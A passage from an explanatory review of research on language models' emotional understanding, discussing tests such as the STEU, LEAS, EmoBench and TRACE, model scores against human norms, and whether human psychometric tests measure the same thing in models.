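The second half of the project is also relevant to this worry. After ChatGPT-4 had taken each test, Schlegel and colleagues gave it the correct answers to the questions it had missed. They then told it to write new questions of the same kind and decide the answers itself, and it wrote 105 scenes.

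To check whether the new scenes were just the old ones with new names, 434 people rated how similar pairs of old and new scenes were on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 105 new scenes, 88% had no average rating of 5 or more with any original. Two of the 19 new STEU scenes had an average rating of 5 or more with an original. In one of them, Chris "felt a wave of contentment" while looking at artwork he had spent weeks perfecting. The original it resembled has no named characters and describes a person reaching a goal by their own actions. So ChatGPT had turned an abstract statement into a story without copying its wording.

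But that scene also names a feeling, so it doesn't test emotion prediction. Neither does the other flagged scene, in which Olivia has "a sense of fulfillment" after volunteering.

Another 467 people then each took the old and new versions of one test. Average scores were 62% on the old versions and 63% on the new ones, close enough for the team to call the difficulty statistically equivalent. The averages across the five tests are this close partly because larger changes on individual tests cancel out. Scores fell from 68% to 47% on GEMOK-Blends and rose from 69% to 93% on the test that includes Surbhi's problem. The new STEU was about as hard as the old one (62% against 63%).

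The average differences in clarity, realism, variety, internal consistency, and correlations with vocabulary and with another emotional intelligence test were small, but none of these met the team's standard for equivalence. Internal consistency is the extent to which people who get some of a test's questions right also get the others right. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. The new STEU scored 0.11, which means its questions have very little in common, and the old one scored 0.41.

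People's scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46 on average. (The 0.46 above is a separate result, which compares how hard people and models found each question.) The correlation was 0.42 for the STEU and 0.27 for GEMOK-Blends, so someone who did well on one version often did no better than average on the other.

These results show that ChatGPT-4 can do more than repeat stored questions. It can invent a situation and assign it an emotion, often the one that people would choose. But it was given the original questions and answers to work from, and its own judgement became the answer key. When half the people get a new GEMOK-Blends question wrong according to that key, either the question is hard or ChatGPT's answer is wrong.

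The biggest gap in the design is that only people took the new questions, so the 88% doesn't show how the six models would have scored on scenes they had never seen. A direct check would have psychologists write new questions from Roseman's theory, keep them offline, and give them to models and people in the same month.

### Older tests of GPT-4 and ChatGPT

Vzorin and colleagues tried to limit memorised answers by giving GPT-4 the Russian version of the MSCEIT, since models have less Russian text to learn from. They asked each question three times in separate chats and left out the sections with pictures, which GPT-4 couldn't process well at the time. People's scores on this test average 100, with a standard deviation of 15.

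GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions (the branch that includes emotion prediction), 103 to 110 for managing them, but 85 to 88 for using them to help thinking. The high score for understanding may partly reflect skill at guessing the popular answer, which the MSCEIT rewards. Testing in Russian also gives limited protection against prior exposure to the test, because a model can apply in Russian what it learned in English.

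Vzorin and colleagues then had GPT-4 explain 25 of its answers on the understanding sections. Of the 19 that were correct, five came with explanations that two psychologists classed as meaningless. One question described Maria, who is ashamed and begins to feel worthless. GPT-4 chose "ashamed", mostly restated the question, and added that the other options were less accurate. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence of good reasoning, though a meaningless explanation doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad, since people can also judge well and explain badly.

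Some of the most striking early scores came from the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), which has 20 scenes, each with two people. Test-takers write freely about how both would feel. Vzorin and colleagues report that ChatGPT scored 2.84 standard deviations above the human average in a 2023 study and 4.26 above it a month later. Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024) reported in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 out of 100. The human norms, from 750 French people, were about 56 for men and 59 for women.

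The LEAS was designed to measure how finely people describe feelings. Its manual lists words for feelings and mental states, each with a score. Vague words and bodily sensations score low, specific emotions score higher, and combinations of different emotions score highest. The scale has no key of correct emotions, so it doesn't check whether the feelings fit the situation.

The LEAS format suits chatbots because it rewards specific and varied emotion words, whether or not they fit the scene. When the scene was a phone call from a doctor about a mother's death, Bard listed shock, grief, sadness, anger, guilt, confusion, disbelief, numbness and emptiness. Most bereaved people would recognise something in that list, but it doesn't predict any particular reaction. A wrong answer could also score well. If a neighbour mends someone's fence as a favour, and a test-taker writes that the owner would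 feel bitter and ashamed while the neighbour felt jealous and afraid, those words are specific and varied enough to earn a high score. A LEAS score of 97 is therefore evidence of a rich emotional vocabulary, but little evidence of accuracy.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Schlegel and colleagues' five tests with models from 2026. The most recent STEU results come from *The Personalization Trap*, in which Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models. They first had nine annotators flag questions whose answer might reasonably depend on someone's background, and dropped nine that at least two annotators had flagged.

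Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, answering 30 of the remaining 33 questions correctly (91%). Fourteen of the 15 models scored above the Australian undergraduates' 60%. Even Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, got 73%. People didn't take this shortened version, so the comparison is rough.

Two models appear in both studies, and both scored lower here. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 69%, compared with 77% in Schlegel and colleagues' study, and DeepSeek V3 got 70%, compared with 81%. Removing nine questions may explain part of the difference. But Haiku's exact score, 69.05%, matches 29 right answers out of 42, so it may have taken the full test. In that case, something else, such as the wording of the prompt, would explain its eight-point drop.

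Fang and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a chatbot remembers facts about its user. They asked the same questions about fictional characters with and without a profile of an advantaged or disadvantaged user. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the answer marked correct is joy. The user's wealth doesn't affect how Kevin feels, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score fell from 91% to 80% with advantaged profiles and 77% with disadvantaged ones. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 85% to 65% and 62%. A few small models improved slightly.

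People get distracted too, and nobody ran the same experiment on them. Still, a 20-point drop from irrelevant details about a third party suggests that a single STEU score describes a model in one setting.

Rerunning the test with current models could show little progress, because 91% is already close to the maximum and the remaining errors may be disagreements with Roseman. Models have more room to improve on FACET, where even Claude Sonnet 4, the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered only about half of the English prediction items correctly. FACET's much longer list of answers probably accounts for much of the difference. The STEU's five options show the test-taker which distinctions matter, and for Alfonso only joy and relief are serious candidates.

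### Does the score mean the same thing for a model?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that human tests are adjusted to a particular population. They compare using these tests on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose the questions and interpret the scores based on how people answer, so they would have to establish again what the score measures for any other kind of test-taker.

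One requirement is called measurement invariance. If X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability the test is meant to measure and g for the group a test-taker belongs to, then for every level of ability y:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of answers. The equation means that people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of answers.

If some students and some models are equally good at working out what people feel, and 70% of the students get Alfonso's question right, about 70% of the models should too. The two groups should also do equally well on the STEU's abstract version, about an unwanted situation that becomes less likely or stops. If all the models get that one right because they have read definitions of relief, it tests their recall of those definitions, while for the students it tests something closer to emotional understanding. The students'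 and models' total scores on the two questions then can't be compared.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers estimate it from patterns in the answers. In the simplest version, the score on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here α reflects how easy the question is, λ how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and ε is noise. Researchers estimate α and λ separately for people and for models and check whether they match. Schlegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between how hard the questions are for people and how hard they are for models, which is a partial match on α but doesn't concern λ. Estimating λ would take many models that differ in ability, and six that mostly make the same mistakes are not enough. Thousands of models can be downloaded, but many are variants of a few originals. Sühr and colleagues also point out that researchers haven't agreed on what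 a representative sample of models would be, or even whether one model counts as an individual or a population.

The meaning of a test score also depends on what else it predicts. MacCann and colleagues gave their 118 students the STEU, tests of recognising emotion in faces and voices, a test of managing emotions, and tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge. The emotion tests clustered together, apart from the others, so a student's STEU score gives some indication of how well that student recognises emotion in faces.

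A model's score on a written emotion test can be a poor clue to how well it reads emotion in pictures. Williams and Rosman also showed their models photographs of people's eyes. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched the Sydney students on the STEU, recognised happiness in 6% of the happy ones, while master's students in Milan had managed 70%. Bard scored 97 on the LEAS but did no better than chance on a similar test with eyes. These models were probably bad at processing images, and newer ones may do much better. But people who understand stories about emotion don't usually have that weakness, so judging the models as we judge people would have led us to expect higher scores on the eye tests.

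GPT-5 gave good answers on FACET but received low ratings for its conversations, so good answers don't guarantee good conversation even when both are in text. *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes the same contrast between excellent test results and chatbots that misread vulnerable users, though it offers clinical opinion rather than measurements.

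*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this kind of check to human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. According to Sühr and colleagues, the models' rankings on the questionnaires did not predict their behaviour in related tasks.

A model can answer questions correctly without working the way people do, just as a calculator gets the right answers without doing arithmetic like a schoolchild. A score of 33 out of 42 on the STEU is therefore sound as a claim about those 42 questions, and Sühr and colleagues accept tests as a way of ranking models. But the 33 correct answers don't establish that the model will understand a friend's silence or a colleague's odd remark. Years of research support roughly that kind of inference for people, but applying it to models would require new evidence.

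Researchers could start by using unpublished questions and checking that the score holds up under irrelevant changes to the prompt but responds to relevant changes in the scene. They could then take a few dozen models with different origins and check whether those with higher STEU scores also come closer to what real people report having felt. They would need to compare models of similar general ability, because larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, including Williams and Rosman's tests. Otherwise, a correlation might show only that some models had more training than others.

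## What happens when the familiar reaction is the wrong answer?

A model that works out emotions from situations should change its answer when a relevant fact changes. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a lost shirt. Texts so often pair loss with sadness that the word "lost" is a surface cue for it. But if the owner was planning to throw the shirt out, sadness is unlikely, and if it was a gift from a relative who has since died, the loss could be devastating. A model that reacts only to the word "lost" will answer "sadness" in both cases and be wrong about the unwanted shirt.

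Sabour and colleagues thought that older collections of labelled text rewarded this habit, because most of their examples followed common patterns, such as a break-up labelled "sad". So they wrote scenes in which the usual pairing of event and emotion leads to a wrong option. They had GPT-4 draft some scenes, but its drafts tended to state the emotion and its cause outright, so the team used them for ideas and wrote the scenes themselves.

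### A good F and a worried mother

In one item, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he thinks it stands for "full", and one of his students gets an F on a hard test. The correct answer is pride, because under the teacher's rule the student has done as well as possible. The models generally chose disappointment, the usual reaction to an F, on the grounds that the student had failed.

In another item, Susan has had countless job rejections. Today she finally gets an offer and starts crying. At that moment her mother walks in, sees her crying and runs to hug her. The options for the mother's emotion are relief, nervousness, anger and delight. Nervousness fits best, because the mother came in after the news and has seen only the tears. She could easily assume that Susan has been rejected again, or that something worse has happened. The models generally chose delight, because her daughter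 had a job at last.

The models answered as if the mother knew what only Susan and the reader know, much like the children who thought Little Red Riding Hood was afraid outside the cottage. The familiar link between tears and bad news leads to the right answer here if the reader applies it to what the mother can see.

When an item rules out the familiar reaction, the remaining answer can be a poor fit. In a third item, someone with a fear of heights has to take the stairs to the top floor of a tall building and regards it as a nice little exercise. The models chose fear. The other options are nervousness, disapproval and excitement, and "excitement" is a strong word for how someone feels when they don't mind taking the stairs.

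A model could also get trick items right by using a shortcut. In the shortened version of the F item that Sabour and colleagues print, pride is the only pleasant option of the four. A model that had learned to avoid the obvious answer could choose pride without understanding the marking rule.

### What GPT-4 scored in 2024

EmoBench has 200 questions about the best response to an emotional dilemma and 200 about emotional understanding. The emotional understanding questions are based on 121 scenes with one to three people, and each asks what a person feels and why. A model gets credit only if it gets both the emotion and the cause right. Random guessing scores 2.62%, about what one would expect with six options for each answer (1/6 × 1/6 = 2.8%).

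The authors wrote the labels themselves, and four of them checked and agreed on each one. They report a kappa of 0.852 for the half about dilemmas, but none for the emotional understanding labels discussed here.

GPT-4 scored highest of the models tested, with 59.75% in English and 54.12% in Chinese. GPT-3.5 scored 33.12% in English. GPT-4 was strongest on complex emotions, such as mixed feelings (72%), and weakest on perspective taking (50.37%), the category that includes the F item and scenes in which a character has a false belief.

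Sabour and colleagues found that people did better than GPT-4 on average, but the people they tested were a small group of young adults who were already good at this kind of question. Only 12 people took each half of the test in each language, and each group answered 30 sampled questions. Their average age was about 23, and they had to answer six other EmoBench questions correctly before taking part.

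### Newer models on the same test

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models on EmoBench in *Social-R1*. They report overall scores of 80.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 80.3% for GPT-5, but these combine both halves of the test. The table shows only emotional understanding, and its last row weights each category by its number of questions.

| Category | GPT-4 (2024), emotion and cause both needed | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
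|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex emotions | 72.5% | 85.7% | 86.7% | 79.6% |
| Emotional cues | 70.5% | 83.9% | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Beliefs and experiences | 54.5% | 80.4% | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| Perspective taking | 50.4% | 81.3% | 76.9% | 71.6% |
| All four | 59.8% | 82.5% | 81.3% | 74.5% |

Wu and colleagues probably marked the newer models more leniently. These models' scores in these four categories often correspond to a whole number of questions plus a half, but their scores on the dilemmas, where each question has only one answer, never do. The most likely explanation is that a model got half a mark for identifying only the emotion or only the cause correctly.

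If so, o3 answered 330 of 400 correctly and 70 incorrectly. The 70 wrong answers could have affected as few as 36 of the 200 questions or as many as 70, so o3 would have scored between 65% and 82% under the original rule. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 would have scored between 62% and 81%. Both ranges are above GPT-4's 59.75%, so both models improved on it, though by an uncertain amount. DeepSeek-R1's range, from 49% to 75%, includes GPT-4's score, so we can't tell whether it improved.

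Some of the improvement may come from models having seen the test in training. *EmoBench*'s questions and answers have been public since 2024, and the paper explains why the student with the F should feel proud. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) lists EmoBench among the fixed tests that may have this problem. There don't seem to be published EmoBench scores for the leading models of late 2026, and a very high score would now be hard to interpret.

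Newly written questions are more informative for this reason. Wu and colleagues wrote 800 multiple-choice questions about mental states, designed so that shortcuts such as choosing the option that shares words with the story would not work. On the questions about emotion, human experts got 91% right, o3 83%, GPT-5 77% and DeepSeek-R1 73%. The models scored below the experts on new questions too, though o3 was only eight points behind.

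### Can a small model learn this from practice questions?

In *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (January 2026), Sreedar, Pillay and Patade tried to teach small models the skills that EmoBench tests. They had a language model act out conversations between therapists and patients, then turned these into about 3,000 multiple-choice questions in EmoBench's format, each with an explanation of the answer. They trained four models on these questions and tested the models on the original EmoBench.

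| Model | Understanding, before | Understanding, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 19.0% | 18.0% |

(Their abstract gives Mistral's later score as 20.5%, but the 47.6% relative gain in their conclusion matches 15.5%.)

Mistral's gain is ten questions out of 200, which could be chance. Llama's gain is too large to be chance, but before training it scored only 13% on the dilemmas, where guessing gets about 24%. A model that scores well below chance is probably failing to give its answers in a usable form, and Sreedar and colleagues say that training made the answer format more reliable. Llama may therefore have learned more about how to present its answers than about emotions. The two models with the best starting scores got slightly worse, and none of the trained models reached the 31% that Qwen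 scored without training.

Wu and colleagues had more success training Qwen3-8B on 700 of their new questions, which were hard to answer with shortcuts. They rewarded sound intermediate reasoning as well as correct answers, and the model's average over both halves of EmoBench rose from 59% to 70%. However, the untrained model had already scored 65% when it answered without reasoning first, so part of the gain only made up for points it had been losing by reasoning. Rewarding correct answers alone produced almost the same average, 69.7%. On perspective taking, the trained model scored 65%, while the untrained model scored 42% with reasoning and 54% without it.

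### Why a pair reveals more than two separate items

A single trick item only shows whether a model avoids the usual emotion once, while pairing it with an item where the usual emotion is correct also shows whether the model can tell the two cases apart. A model that has learned one usual emotion for each event and ignores everything else would get the trick item wrong and the other right.

| Event | Ordinary version | Changed version | The model's two answers |
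|---|---|---|---|
| A student gets an F | F is a fail: disappointment | F is the top mark: pride | Disappointment, disappointment |
| A man loses a shirt | A gift from his late father: sadness | He was about to throw it out: indifference | Sadness, sadness |
| A friend says "come with me" | To the cinema: joy | To a building that is on fire: fear | Joy, joy |
| A woman's flight is late | She will miss a wedding: frustration | She overslept and can still catch it: relief | Frustration, frustration |

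On a test with only the ordinary versions, this model scores 100% and seems to understand emotions perfectly. If the test includes both versions of each event, the model scores 50% when each version is marked separately and 0% when it must get both right to earn credit.

Another model might also get four of the eight items right by answering both versions correctly for the F and the shirt and both incorrectly for the other two events. Marking items separately would give both models 50%. Marking by pairs would give the first model 0% and the second 50%, because the second used the relevant fact for two events.

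The test also needs pairs in which a detail changes but the emotion should stay the same, for example if the woman's late flight leaves from gate 12 instead of gate 14. If every pair had different answers, a model could do well by changing its answer whenever the wording changed.

### Time, place and people

*“Going to a trap house” conveys more fear* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a test of 1,626 short scenes built from both kinds of pair. Of these, 918 form the sensitivity test, in which changing the time, the place or a fact about a person should change the emotion. In one pair, Cameron tells Jan she can come along, either to the mall or to a trap house, where people deal drugs. Jan's emotion is joy if they're going to the mall and fear if they're going to the trap house. The other 708 scenes form the robustness test, in which the change shouldn't matter. In one pair,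 Tracy takes her dog to the park for fun either twice a day or once a week, and the answer is joy both times.

Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the changes and chose the labels from a list of 64 emotions. They had passed a qualification test that 81% of candidates failed, but they weren't specialists in emotion, and 97% lived in the United States. Each scene became a four-option question. In the sensitivity test, one of the wrong options is always the correct emotion for the other version, so a model's stock answer is among the options for both versions.

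Jeon and colleagues scored the models by single scene and by pair. OpenAI's o1 had the best average of the ten models in their main results. The table gives o1's scores when it was told to reason step by step.

| | Sensitivity, single scenes | Sensitivity, pairs | Robustness, single scenes | Robustness, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 6.3% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% | 47.5% | 75.4% | 61.3% |
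| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 62.7% | 84.3% | 72.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9% | 61.4% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| o1 | 81.9% | 66.2% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| People | 93.1% | 86.3% | 97.1% | 95.7% |

o1's score drops from 82% to 66% when it must get both versions in a pair right, but any test-taker who makes mistakes will score lower on pairs. If o1's success on one version were independent of its success on the other, it would get both right 0.819 × 0.819 = 67% of the time, which is almost exactly its score. A model that mostly repeated stock answers would score well below that. This comparison is imprecise because some pairs are easier than others, which raises the pair score and could hide a moderate tendency to repeat answers. On the sensitivity test, o1 got both versions wrong in only about 2% of pairs and exactly one wrong in 31%, so it usually understood one version of the scene but often failed to adjust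 to the other.

Changes of time were the hardest for o1. In a run without step-by-step instructions, it got 57% of those pairs right, against 67% for changes to a person and 74% for changes of place. People got 83%, 92% and 84% respectively. In one time pair, Sydney falls ill either the day before an important job interview, where the correct answer is anxiety, or the day after it, where it is sadness. o1 answered "anxiety" both times. Its explanation for the second case was that Sydney might be worrying about the result or a follow-up interview.

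Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on emotionally loaded words such as "interview". That may be true, but worrying after an interview is also a reasonable reaction. Their other detailed example has the same weakness. Kai gets dirty pond water off her chest before her wedding, and the correct answer is frustration, but the model chose joy. Jeon and colleagues suspect that it links weddings with joy, but its stated reason was that Kai had managed to clean herself up in time.

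Part of the gap between models and people comes from how Jeon and colleagues built the test. They kept a scene only if three workers all chose the correct label, either at first or after a revision, so people were bound to score highly. GPT-4o selected most of the wrong options for how likely they were to mislead a model. The human scores are also majority votes of five workers, which remove individual mistakes. In a separate check on 60 scenes, ten workers answering alone still got between 80% and 93% of pairs right over both tests, while o1's average over both was 72%. The gap would probably be smaller on scenes that hadn't been filtered this way.

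### Two people in the same scene

A pair can also keep the event fixed and ask about two people, as CHIARO does with Maya's early acceptance and Jordan's reaction to it. Bommana and colleagues compared the two annotators' first answers with the final labels, and the annotators scored 93.0 on macro-F1, against 67.3 for GPT-5.5. But the annotators had settled those labels themselves, so the comparison favours them.

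CHIARO's pairs reveal less than TRACE's about stock answers. Each question offers five positive emotions for one person and five negative emotions for the other, so the options already show that Maya feels good and Jordan feels bad. This prevents the most basic stock answer, giving both of them the same happy reaction to an acceptance email. Bommana and colleagues also scored the two answers separately, without requiring a model to get both right.

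One emotion classifier, which looks mainly for expressed emotion, scored 79.6 on ordinary online comments with the same ten labels but only 29.0 on CHIARO. The lack of emotion words isn't the only cause of this drop, because the classifier also had no information about which person a question was about.

Another result makes the scores of larger models harder to interpret. Bommana and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 800 CHIARO scenes and tested it on scenes it had not seen. It got 69.5% of the answers right, and 73.5% when they added training examples from online comments. GPT-5.5, without that training, got about 68% on the full set. RoBERTa seems unlikely to have understood people's lives better than GPT-5.5. It had probably learned patterns that link these scenes to their labels, for example that a scene with a helper usually means gratitude. A scene can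 contain such patterns even if it avoids emotion words.

### Do trick items just test careful reading?

Someone who answers "disappointment" to the F item may understand pride but have skimmed past the sentence about the marking rule. A reader who notices the rule only needs to know that people are proud of top marks, which is itself a familiar pairing. A model could therefore pass by reading carefully and then giving the stock emotion for a top mark.

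This is a fair description of the F item, but it fits the one about Susan's mother less well. The text never states that the mother doesn't know about the offer. A reader could remember every word and still answer "delight", because the correct answer depends on inferring what she can know from when she enters the room. Even for the F item, if emotions depend on what an event means for a person's goals, as appraisal theory holds, then finding out what an F means to this student is part of understanding what the student feels.

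o1's mistakes on TRACE provide more direct evidence. Jeon and colleagues read the model's reasoning behind 50 of them. In three, the reasoning left out the changed detail. In 24 it underestimated or overlooked the detail's emotional effect, in 16 it got the direction of the effect wrong, and in seven it gave the detail too much weight. The model had apparently read about Sydney's interview correctly but misjudged what it meant for her.

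Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 80 questions from eight tests of social reasoning, including EmoBench. People checked each stage of the models' written reasoning. The strongest models identified the story's facts correctly more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy dropped by almost 25 points when they had to work out what those facts implied about someone's mind.

Both checks are small, and both rely on the assumption that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. But Wu and colleagues found that models often start discussing the answer options before going through the story, which suggests that some of the reasoning justifies an answer the model already favoured.

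TRACE's robustness test provides evidence that doesn't depend on written reasoning. The changed detail doesn't affect the correct answer, so a model can overlook it and still get the pair right. If o1's only problem were missing such details, it should have got nearly all of these pairs right, but it failed 21% of them. Some of those failures may come from misreading another part of the scene or from a debatable label.

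Instructions to think step by step also help less than we would expect if the objection were right. They lowered GPT-4's EmoBench score slightly, from 59.75% to 58.25%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on TRACE's sensitivity pairs from 63.6% to 61.4%, though GPT-4o gained three points on the same pairs. But such instructions don't guarantee careful reading. Sabour and colleagues noticed that the models mostly used the extra steps to assess the options one by one rather than to follow the character through the events of the story.

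Test builders could separate the two skills by first asking about the facts, such as what an F means in this class or what Susan's mother knows when she walks in, and then asking about the emotion. A model that got only the first question right would have understood the scene well enough but misjudged the feeling. EmoBench comes close to this by asking for both the emotion and its cause, but it combines the two answers into one mark. Separate scores would show how often a model can explain what happened to the student and still choose disappointment.

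## Do models work from the character's goals and beliefs?

If someone answers "pride" for the student with the F because they understand the marking rule, they can also use that understanding in other ways. They will change their answer if they learn that the student hoped to fail and drop the subject. If they hear only that a student got an F and left the room beaming, they will suspect that the F meant something unusual or that the student wanted it.

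If a model works from a character's goals and beliefs, its prediction should shift in the right direction when an appraisal changes, and the model should be able to reason backwards from the emotion to the appraisal. Researchers should also find internal states that represent the appraisal, and altering those states should change the model's answer.

### Amy and the two colleges

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, tested inference in both directions with 1,280 questions built from a template. A language model filled in the character's goal, how much control she thinks she has, and what happens. In one story, Amy applies to a local state college and a private liberal arts college, and wants to go to only one of them. She thinks either that she can influence the decision or that admission is mostly random. One college then accepts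 her and the other rejects her. The researchers used appraisal theory to assign an emotion to each of the eight versions.

| Amy wants | She thinks admission is | State college accepts her | Private college accepts her |
|---|---|---|---|
| State college | Something she can influence | Joyful | Frustrated |
| State college | Mostly random | Grateful | Disappointed |
| Private college | Something she can influence | Frustrated | Joyful |
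| Private college | Mostly random | Disappointed | Grateful |

Every version contains one acceptance and one rejection, so a model can't infer the emotion from those words alone. A place at the state college can lead to any of the four emotions.

Each version gives four questions, which ask for Amy's emotion, her goal, her sense of control or the outcome, given the other three. Suppose she got into the state college, thought she could influence the decision, and is joyful. A model has to combine the outcome with the emotion to work out which college she wanted. Either fact alone is consistent with her wanting either college, so a model that used only one would get about half of such questions right.

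There were ten stories of this kind and ten about whether an outcome was safe and expected. Each story had 32 questions, plus another 32 that included a picture of the character's face.

Gandhi and colleagues collected about 20 answers per question from 567 people and used the most common answer as the key. In the stories about safety, the emotions that theory supplied matched this key only 41% of the time, while the average person agreed with the majority of the others 69% of the time. A model that had merely memorised the theory's pairings would have scored about 41% on these questions. The three models tested scored between 60% and 79% when told to reason step by step.

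The table compares the average person with one of the models on several kinds of question, all asked without pictures. Random guessing would score 25% on the emotion questions and 50% on the others.

| What the test-taker infers | Average person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, in the safety stories | 69% | Claude 3 Opus, 79% |
| Outcome, in stories like Amy's | 92% | GPT-4 Turbo, 81% |
| Outcome, in the safety stories | 76% | GPT-4 Turbo, 90% |
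| The character's goal | 86% | GPT-4 Turbo, 89% |
| The character's sense of control | 73% | Claude 3 Opus, 81% |
| Whether the character felt safe | 70% | Claude 3 Opus, 61% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the third model, did much worse on some of these. It scored 58% for outcomes in stories like Amy's, not far above what guessing would score.

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on inferring goals from 71% to 89%, and Claude's from 71% to 77%. On EmoBench and TRACE, the same instruction helped little or not at all. One likely reason is that Gandhi and colleagues' stories state most of the relevant facts outright, so the model needs only a short deduction. In a version where Amy hopes to get into Stanford and applied to Harvard only to please her parents, the model infers from her unhappy look that she must have got into Harvard. But in the scene with Susan's mother, the hard part is noticing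 what the mother doesn't know, and writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that the model will notice it.

### How a model can beat the average person

Gandhi and colleagues call some of these results "superhuman", which is accurate only in the sense that a model can pick the most popular answer more reliably than people do, because its answer doesn't vary with mood, attention or personal history. Suppose Amy gets the place she wanted in what she considers a lottery, and 14 of 20 people judge that she feels grateful while six answer "joyful". The average person agrees with the majority 70% of the time, while a model that answers "grateful" scores 100%.

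But if 20 real applicants in Amy's position had the same split of feelings, the model would be wrong about six of them, and the story contains no details that would identify those six.

The size of Claude's lead is also less certain than the reported margin suggests. Gandhi and colleagues give its 79% score a margin of about two points, but the score is based on only 80 questions, all variations on ten stories. The formula used for FACET gives a margin of about nine points for 80 questions, which is roughly the size of the lead.

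### Split or steal

Amy's stories vary her goal and her sense of control. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) looks at fairness and blame. In its main story, John and Bill are on a game show with a $10,000 prize. They promise each other that they will split the money, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they share the prize. If only one steals, he takes all of it, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

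The story then gives their choices. It may also say whether John thinks the outcome is fair and whom he considers mainly responsible. The text never names his emotion, but it often states his appraisals. Two other stories have the same structure, one about rival companies and one about a couple deciding whether to commit. Three stories, four outcomes, three versions of fairness and four of responsibility make 144 combinations, and three wordings of each make 432 items.

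The models chose from anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief, and the correct answers came from a key based on appraisal theory. Gemma 7B scored 57.9%, OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%, compared with 17% for guessing. These scores are hard to judge without human scores, and the key may make them harder to judge. The published predictions link Bill's betrayal to anger, disappointment and regret, and Yeo and Jaidka don't explain how they chose one correct answer.

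The pattern of the models' ratings is more informative. When the story said that John found the outcome unfair, Gemma rated him as very angry whatever had happened. Anger makes sense if Bill stole, but much less if John stole and went home with $10,000, since he would then presumably mean that the outcome was unfair to Bill. Guilt would fit better, and although it isn't on the list, anger is still an odd choice. Gemma seems to have linked the word "unfair" to anger regardless of who had lost out.

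John should be angriest when he has split, Bill has stolen and John holds Bill responsible, but responsibility had almost no effect on the models' ratings. The models answered direct questions about responsibility correctly, so they hadn't missed the sentence about it. The scale may have hidden some of the effect, though, because it had only three steps, from "not angry" to "very angry", and the betrayal alone could be enough for a model to choose "very angry".

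Another 150 items reversed the task, stating John's emotion and asking what the two men had chosen and how John saw it. For anger, disappointment and regret, the models tended to answer that John had split and Bill had stolen. Yeo and Jaidka's own predictions allow that answer for all three emotions, so it is weak evidence for their view that models confuse similar emotions. The ratings of blame are better evidence. Llama's didn't differ significantly between the six emotions, so whether John was angry or regretful made little difference to its ratings of how much he blamed Bill or himself. All four models did connect emotions with whether John had got what he wanted.

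### The same problem with fruit and with films

A real understanding of goals should also carry over from one subject to another. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with predictions of actions. In one set of problems, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which holds apples and which holds oranges, and he likes one fruit or both. The model predicts which container he will open. Each fruit problem has a counterpart in which a visitor to a film festival chooses between a film that starts in five minutes and one that starts in 90, with beliefs about which is an action film and which is a romance.

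On the fruit questions, GPT-4o's answers mostly fitted a simple model of rational choice, but its predictions for the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred beliefs from an action, its answers correlated fairly well between settings (0.78), but when it inferred desires, they hardly correlated at all (0.18). Some difference is reasonable, because an 85-minute wait may put people off more than a short walk, but that doesn't easily explain why the inferences about what someone likes differed so much.

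This version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models may do better. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) gave models tasks in which they had to act on what others knew rather than describe it. Models released before mid-2025 failed all of them, while more recent ones matched people at modelling what others knew. But those tasks concern knowledge and beliefs, and a model that tracks what John knows could still misjudge how he feels about it.

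### Asking models how they would feel

Researchers can also ask models for the appraisals directly. *Do Machines Think Emotionally?* (Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoRE, a benchmark built from 308 everyday scenes meant to evoke 15 emotions, including happiness and contempt. For each scene, seven models named the emotion and answered 16 appraisal questions, such as how pleasant the situation was, how much effort it would take, how certain the outcome was, and whether they had been cheated.

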